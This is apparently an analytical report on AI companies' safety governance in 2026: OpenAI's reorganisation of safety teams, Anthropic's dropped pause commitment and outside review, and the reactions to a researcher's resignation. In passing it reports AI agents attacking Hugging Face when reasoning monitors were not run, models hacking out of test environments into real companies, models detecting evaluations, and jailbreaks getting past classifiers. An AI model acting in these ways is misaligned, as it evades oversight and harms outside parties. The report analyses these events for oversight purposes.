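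Rosie Campbell's testimony supports part of each side's account. OpenAI let members of her team and the Superalignment team look for other jobs at the company, which fits its claim that it was moving people rather than getting rid of them, but she found none that would have let her continue her work. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

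Lawyers cross-examined Campbell on other matters, and Piedmont Exedra's account mentions no challenge to her testimony about the teams' closure. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked which of her old projects were still running and who was working on them. They may have thought the question irrelevant to the lawsuit, or not known the answer.

Achiam was well placed to reply to Campbell, since his team was supposed to take over some of her team's projects. He was still chief futurist when he testified that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and to its mission. Local News Matters, another California news site, reported that he also described telling Musk at a 2018 staff meeting that a race to build AGI would be unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass on it for standing up to Musk.

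In a short cross-examination, Musk's lawyer, Alexandra Eynon, asked what Achiam's equity in OpenAI was worth, and he agreed it was more than $10 million. That gave him a reason to speak well of the company, though the trophy is some evidence that he would criticise powerful people when he disagreed with them. A bigger problem is that his reported testimony was so general. Local News Matters mentions no question about why OpenAI had closed his team three months earlier, or what its seven members were doing now.

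Piedmont Exedra's report of Altman's testimony doesn't mention the safety teams. Altman's lawyer asked mainly about Musk's wish to control OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer asked mainly about Altman's honesty.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't support either side's account of what happened to the teams. The judge said that the trial was not about AI safety, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May because he had sued too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

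### How to tell the two accounts apart

OpenAI's account and its critics' account lead to different expectations about things that an auditor with access to the company could check.

| Evidence | If OpenAI spread the work | If OpenAI ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Former team members spend most of their time on the same problems | They have other duties or have left |
| Projects | Each old project has a named owner and recent results | Projects stop soon after the team closes |
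| Publications | Research on controlling superintelligence keeps appearing | New papers deal almost entirely with current models |
| Reporting lines | Safety staff can take a concern past the executive who wants to launch | They can only go through that executive |
| Power to stop a launch | Safety staff still win delays that cost the company money | They win fewer delays, even as the risks grow |

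Counting the people who stayed is not enough to tell whether the safety work continued, because their jobs may have changed. OpenAI moved all seven members of the Mission Alignment team to other teams, so the move did not reduce its headcount. If each of them now spent one day a week on the old work, together they would do the work of 1.4 full-time people, and nobody would be responsible for deciding what they should do next.

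Closing a team also makes neglect of its work harder to see. In 2024 the Superalignment team could complain that leaders had refused its requests for compute, because as a single team it had a list of those requests and a pledge to compare them with. If the same researchers had been spread across six groups, each group might have been refused a small amount of compute without anyone noticing that every request for alignment work had been refused.

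There is much better evidence that OpenAI kept doing alignment research. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, described their work there in an open letter of October 2026. Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang, who returned to OpenAI in 2025, helped lead its programme on safety cases. Balesni worked on alignment tests. They had no reason to flatter the company at that moment, yet they wrote that they had been "immensely proud" to be part of the team.

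Concern about safety had also spread well beyond the specialists. According to the same letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", many times more than had ever worked on the Superalignment team. The claim that OpenAI abandoned safety work after May 2024 is therefore wrong. But OpenAI may still have abandoned the Superalignment team's plan to automate alignment research so that it could keep up with superintelligence. Much of the work described in the letter concerns models that OpenAI already has. That work is useful, and some of its methods may be needed later, but an auditor would still want to know who is now responsible for the original plan.

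### Who can delay a release

Critics say that a safety team without its own leader, budget and authority loses the power to delay a release. This is a weak objection to the first three reorganisations, because executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee hold that power, and the teams that OpenAI closed did research, gave advice or promoted the mission. When Korbak and his colleagues appealed to the people responsible for overseeing safety, they wrote to that committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

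Having a separate research team didn't guarantee a proper review either. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. OpenAI released that model in November 2023, when the Superalignment team was four months old. Molo's expert on charities, David Schizer, testified that a board should not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true.

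The objection is much stronger against the July 2026 change. The committee's four directors work part-time and depend on employees to tell them what the tests found. If those employees answer to the head of research, he could get a model released without overruling the committee, by deciding that a worrying result needs more study or isn't serious enough to send to the board. The directors might never learn of the result. Nobody has shown that Chen has done this, but it would be harder to do if the head of safety systems reported directly to the committee.

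Integration might also have prevented the summer's worst failure, when OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A single executive responsible for both the experiments and the monitoring would have had less excuse for not running the monitors. But that executive could decide that monitoring slowed the experiments down, and no independent colleague would be there to object.

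The evidence since the merger is mixed. Experts whom Nolan quoted in Fortune on 25 July thought the models that attacked Hugging Face might already have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause. OpenAI did not say until 18 August that it had preliminary evidence of a model at its Critical level. In September, though, it cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain publicly explained the model's faults. Those actions are consistent with safety staff still having influence after the merger, although the company was under unusual scrutiny at the time because of the Hugging Face attack.

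Zico Kolter testified at the trial in May that his committee had formally asked for a delay twice, both times before the merger. That is probably still the most useful figure from an OpenAI official. For a fair comparison, an auditor would need the number of formal requests since July and a list of the delays that safety staff asked Glaese or Chen for and did not get.

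## Anthropic's defence of its weakened commitment to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, and its leaders spent much of the year defending the decision.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of the policy around AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level set out the security and release safeguards that a model with certain dangerous abilities would need. The company committed to pause training or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards.

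Staff would test models for warning signs every three months and each time effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, training would stop while staff investigated. If they found that the test was too cautious, they could write a better one and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights and executives would decide whether to delete them.

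Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only after consulting governments.

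Outsiders had good reason to take this as a promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed a British government proposal for similar policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

By May 2025 the promise was weaker. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could use interim measures if they gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. Otherwise it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. If a model needed better security than Anthropic had, the company would still pause training of any model at least as capable. But another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be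 adding little to the total risk. This was close to the excuse it had ruled out in 2023. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and work hard to persuade the American government to regulate them.

### What the February 2026 version changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic justified it as an answer to a collective action problem. Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

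The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do from what it plans to do regardless of what others do. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even groups backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself, but at that stage it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

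Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own precautions matched theirs. Neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor were close behind Anthropic.

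| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay the model | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models | Report the risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
| A close competitor is careless | Keep the same standards, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its standards | No promise to delay |
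| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Keep the same standards | Keep the same standards | Delay until it contains the risk or loses its lead |

Anthropic replaced the general promise with two new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Researchers at the think tank GovAI were rather negative about the change at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* ended up more positive, because the new documents could make the company more transparent and Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. But the documents still depended largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

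### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his resignation letter on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a whole series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society more broadly. He also wrote that he was grateful for his work at Anthropic, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and that he hoped to study poetry.

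Sharma's letter doesn't mention the RSP. He may have known that a weaker version was coming, since colleagues had been working on it for a year. His line about values could be an objection to that version, but it could also be about many other things. He named no decision that he opposed, so the letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise, but not that he resigned over the pause.

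### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarised the company's defence for Time magazine when the policy came out. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version, defended it at length on LessWrong. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he was speaking for himself and took significant responsibility for the change. He thought the old policy had been making Anthropic's safety work worse, and did not present the change as a sad necessity.

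Karnofsky began with security. The old policy implied that once models reached certain abilities, Anthropic would have to protect their weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic, such as offering models only in very limited settings. He cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security it described.

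He also doubted that a pause would alarm the right people. He expected a long "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that its model is safe and the point where it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic was already in one. In May 2025 it had turned on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that stopped training because of evidence like this would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

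This is a good argument against a pause whose only purpose is to send a warning. It is weaker against a pause that gives a company time to finish its safeguards, which was the purpose Anthropic gave in 2023. A company can use that time even if nobody else is alarmed. Karnofsky answers that other companies would use the time too, and that some of them care less about safety. How much that matters depends on how far behind those companies are and how much worse they would behave, but he declined to name the ones he had in mind.

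Karnofsky also argued that the earlier commitment made honest reporting harder. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected people to report more honestly once they no longer had to worry that their findings would stop the business.

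The testimony is credible because an insider gains nothing by admitting to this sort of pressure. It also shows that the old commitment had some force, since people wouldn't worry about triggering a rule they expected the company to ignore. Anthropic could have dealt with the pressure by having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it removed the penalty first and left compulsory outside review for later.

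Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked best where its goals were ambitious but achievable. His example was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. The company built classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests, and running them required many departments to cooperate. He doubted this would have happened without something like the RSP. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone serious could still get past the defences in about ten hours. His evidence turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections did not then cover. One of the people behind that demonstration added that they had later beaten the biological defences too, after about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the flaw when they reported it.

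Karnofsky was less sure about security. The old policy had led Anthropic to focus on a few impressive measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worried that the company had neglected many small improvements that would protect it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees who already had access to the weights. In May 2025, the month it adopted the stronger protections, Anthropic excluded those employees from the standard. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the risks in question didn't depend much on theft. That may be right, but it is awkward for a company to narrow a requirement just as it takes effect.

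He also did not expect any leading AI company to pause or significantly slow its work on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses that summer and in September are a partial counterexample, though they followed serious incidents and the first was short. Still, they show that a company can stop for a while and continue to compete, and the old RSP would often have required no more than that.

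### What staff had told outsiders

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the RSP, and that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others went ahead. METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for that situation. But he admitted that the policy had given people the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

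Habryka replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a commitment and that he should hold the company to it. When he said that Anthropic could never secure its models against state-backed hackers, employees told him that the company was on track to do so and would pause if it failed. He thought their confidence had done harm outside the company, because people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI had assumed that China could not steal the result, partly because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, who he said had been clear and consistent with him throughout.

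He quoted an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. Someone had complained that the RSP didn't say when Anthropic would actually pause, and Hubinger had answered that it plainly did. Hubinger now replied that he had been describing the policy as it stood then, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. He added that he had always said RSPs would work mainly by turning into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so he said it made sense for the new version to rely on transparency.

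Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all. The owner could truthfully say the first policy had been clear, but users would still feel cheated because they had asked what would happen to their messages, not what the policy said that week.

Habryka's argument is stronger. Hubinger described the text accurately, but the question was when Anthropic would really stop. The text also counts against the company. The 2025 footnote let Anthropic lower its standards once a competitor had passed a threshold without proper safeguards. In the February 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that a situation in which others raced ahead of a company that had paused "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy before it needed the escape clause, rather than using it.

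Karnofsky opposed waiting because he thought that dropping the rule at the last moment would send a much worse signal to other companies, and that staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals in the meantime. He also pointed out that the revision had taken a year of effort, so "we can revise anytime" was a poor description of how the RSP worked. These are reasons to think the change was wise and openly made, but it may still have broken what many people had understood as a promise.

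### Who inside Anthropic can object

A company that can change its own promises needs someone with the power to block those changes. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors and is supposed to hold the company to its public mission.

Before the February change, critics and defenders had argued online about how much this was worth. The critic who started the argument thought Anthropic's leaders would get around their formal rules whenever investors or competitors pressed them hard enough, and urged employees to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. One commenter trusted the current leaders but agreed that a binding check was extremely important, because leaders change and the sums at stake keep growing. The commenter thought the trust provided one, since it would choose most of the board, had to be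 consulted about the RSP and saw safety reports before the company went ahead with a model.

Another commenter found it very implausible that the leaders were conspiring to deceive their staff, given how many of those staff had left OpenAI in protest at such behaviour. The commenter saw a more likely danger that well-meaning leaders would hold biased beliefs about what served the mission, or describe their decisions in self-serving ways without noticing. Karnofsky's later account of the pressure on risk assessments fits that description well.

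The February policy changed the check that the first commenter had relied on. Under version 2.2, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) decided that safeguards were good enough, they had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.0, they approve a Risk Report and then promptly share it with the board and the trust. The new rule is stricter when Anthropic justifies a decision largely by saying that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, because the board and the trust must then both approve the report. The stricter requirement is sensible, since an ambitious company would be most tempted to use that argument.

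### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October 2026 in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Somebody had leaked a bill that Anthropic was proposing to Congress, and Calvin had responded with nine reasons to doubt that it was still the company it said it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, set the two lists side by side. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger behind thezvi.)

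| What Calvin objected to | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude leading 26 percent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business, which began before the "Pacing the Frontier" petition |
| Dropping the unilateral commitment to pause, and writing a weaker compliance framework that did not bind its internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
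| A letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would override many state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last group but thought even a well-run company should expect to make some mistakes. He then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at serious cost to its business. It had backed California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocked a great many biology requests, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Department of War, supported limits on exporting chips and refused to sell to Chinese companies. It had also published extensive safety reports and pledged 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

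Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive and didn't think any of them was a scheme. However, he thought circumstances had forced several of them. Amodei showed that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but Calvin had asked, among other things, what would make it stop. Only the delay to Mythos comes close to an answer, and that was a case-by-case decision, the kind Anthropic now prefers to make.

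Amodei's deeper argument rests on his hope of starting a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and others have to raise their standards to match. He wrote that such practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". If that is right, Anthropic would lose its influence as well as its revenue in a long pause. But the same argument applies at every level of danger, so a company that believes it does good only while it leads will always have a reason not to stop. The 2023 policy had protected Anthropic from having to decide mid-race whether to stop.

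### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, written by scientists, lawyers and technologists. The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It said Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and had used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges.

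*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the statement's organisers had the February change to the RSP in mind. They also objected that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI) to investors as one of its main advantages, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) described the coalition as rare. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible.

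The signatories are so varied that they can't have agreed on what a safe company would do. Some think Anthropic should stop, while others run their own AI businesses and mostly dislike its influence over regulation. Their signatures are therefore better evidence that Anthropic has annoyed many kinds of people than that it has failed any particular test of safety.

"Quietly" is also an unfair description of the February change. Anthropic announced the change and published the full text, and the man who led the drafting explained it at length and answered hostile questions. The word better fits the narrower standard of May 2025, which most readers would have had to study the change log to notice.

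The organisers were right that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic gave the same defence that Kaplan, Karnofsky and Amodei had already given, that a company can warn about a race and still do more good by taking part. The charge about investors is harder to answer with that defence, because a company that sees self-improving AI as a danger it must face, since others will build it anyway, would not normally advertise it as a reason to buy shares.

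### METR's test of Anthropic's reporting

Anthropic now asks people to rely on its reports and on outsiders who check them. Under the February policy, these outsiders may not have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and can publish criticism of its reasoning and of what Anthropic has removed from the public version.

But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Karnofsky admitted that the requirement should ideally begin earlier and that he had run out of time to refine it. He said Anthropic had almost no experience of outside review and struggled to find impartial reviewers, because many of its staff have friends in AI safety groups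 and may donate to them. He also said the company would start seeking reviews voluntarily straight away.

METR, which had helped develop the idea of these policies, provided the most important test so far. Anthropic gave it access to internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

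Readers can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Outside review is still useful here, because METR saw the evidence and could tell the public that the missing parts mattered.

In a separate review the same month, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. The finding supports outside review, because it shows that an assessor with real access can contradict the company in public. It also weakens confidence in the reports and counts against Karnofsky's hope that staff would describe risks more frankly without the threat of a pause, since Anthropic had removed that threat six months before the August report. The understatement may have been an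 honest mistake about something that was changing fast. Either way, the correction took about three months, and at twice the old speed, models improve as much in that time as they used to in six months.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic had already revised the policy three times in April and May, and had issued version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July. After these changes, the threshold covered acceleration the company expected as well as acceleration it had already seen.

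The February threshold is double the average pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR's figure is a doubling of the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI advanced by an average of 10 units a year in the first period, so that the threshold is 20. If it advanced by 12 units a year in the second period, double that is 24 and Anthropic has passed the threshold, but if it advanced by 9, the result is 18 and Anthropic hasn't. METR also measured only tasks with clear goals, and models may be improving more slowly at the vaguer parts of research.

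Anthropic's willingness to declare the threshold early partly supports Karnofsky's argument. He had written that under the old policy, admitting to something like this could have forced the company to pause, and that he had felt pressure not to admit it. Under the new policy, the company could admit it with much less serious consequences. But if the organisers of the November statement are right that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a strength, the admission may not have hurt the company at all.

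The declaration also shows how soon the old promise might have mattered. In February, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching abilities like these within two years, and the company made the declaration less than nine months later. The old safeguards applied to models that already had the abilities, so a company relying on forecasts might have had a little longer before it needed them. On Karnofsky's own reading, though, Anthropic would soon have had to protect its model weights from the best state-backed hackers or stop training, and he had seen no way to protect them in time.

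## The Anthropic staff who agreed with Jacob Coxon and stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before the company declared it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The leader of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed with part of this the next day, and the chief executive did the same within a week, but both stayed at the company.

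### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. The blogger paddo (2026) quoted from five of them in *I Agree With Jacob*. In the first, Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. In his third post, he accused executives of choosing their words to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he expected AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power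 and resources".

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

His fifth and sixth posts were about what to do. He wrote that the endgame of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" and that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

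Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. But employees can call for different conditions without resigning, as more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies had done in July when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

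The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

This is compatible with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, because a company can follow all its safety procedures and still be irresponsible if nobody yet knows how to build the technology safely. Coxon's complaint was about the race itself, so Anthropic could not have refuted it by publishing its test records.

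### How much Coxon could have known

As a pretraining researcher, Coxon saw firsthand how quickly models improve. He was less well placed to judge whether the safety teams' methods would work on much stronger systems, although he had seen some of the difficulties. For example, he told Mills that models knowing when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

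Reports conflict over how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Mills four months. The Daily Caller reported that he joined in July, which would make it a little over two months at most, and paddo noted that some critics put it at six weeks. Coxon's figure fits his statement that staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest and that he left two months short. On any of these figures, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

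Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving early. This was a smaller sacrifice than Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo had already earned the shares he expected to lose. But Coxon could say that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly, and a ban on improving models would probably hurt both companies.

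Sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently planned his publicity. Paddo replied that anyone leaving with a message would do the same, and that it did not change what employees still at the companies confirmed.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024. The number of views isn't evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggested that the public was more willing to listen because so many people had turned against data centres that year.

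### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it.

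The Next Web took Hubinger's statement to mean that Anthropic was not on a path to a solution. His wording was a little weaker, since a company can be on track without anyone being able to tell. But his statement was very close to what Leike said about OpenAI in 2024 after resigning.

Hubinger endorsed only part of the thread. He confirmed what Anthropic's staff believe and described the state of their research, but his description of the company as "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was not acting responsibly. His 10 percent figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against a record of similar events.

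Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from several developers that had hacked out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

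Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg, who described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher.

All three work on safety, so they know more than Coxon did about the state of alignment research, and their word on it is better evidence than his. Their views are a less reliable guide to what most people at Anthropic think, because people who choose safety work are probably more worried than their colleagues. Marks's remark about senior staff would be important if true, but he did not explain how he knew. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence.

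News reports also concentrated on the employees who agreed, because their agreement was surprising, and paid less attention to those who saw things differently. According to Nolan, executives at both companies had argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. If so, competing to build better models would also produce some of the safety Coxon wanted. But a stronger model can do more harm when it goes wrong. A model that misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time is five times as harmful on average.

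Anthropic had no official comment at first. According to paddo, it later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations. Anthropic's statement could be true without addressing Hubinger's point, since Hubinger had not been comparing the company with its competitors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution". In a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, he had called it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and had supported both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Pachocki also thought developers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which is a reason to keep building it. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run nine days before the post. Two OpenAI safety employees wrote, also in a personal capacity,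 that the companies should slow down.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview the same day, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave recursive self-improvement as the first of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that developers should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

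The other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Amodei had thought it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. He believed an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

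He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees to check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance could be verified.

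| Question | Coxon | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should models stop improving? | Perhaps, under a temporary ban | No, but they should improve more slowly |
| Who should decide? | Private companies should not decide alone | Companies and democratic governments, and later other governments too |
| What can happen straight away? | Researchers can demand different conditions | Companies let in evaluators and keep training |

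Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company pacing itself can therefore train a stronger model if it takes enough time to align and safeguard the model and outsiders confirm that it has. The sort of ban Coxon mentioned would prevent the company from training one even if it thought its safeguards were ready.

Paddo complained that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". This was too harsh, because Amodei had asked governments to help limit how fast his company could go. But in September he had promised only to let evaluators in, not to let them stop a training run, so Anthropic would still set its own pace until governments acted.

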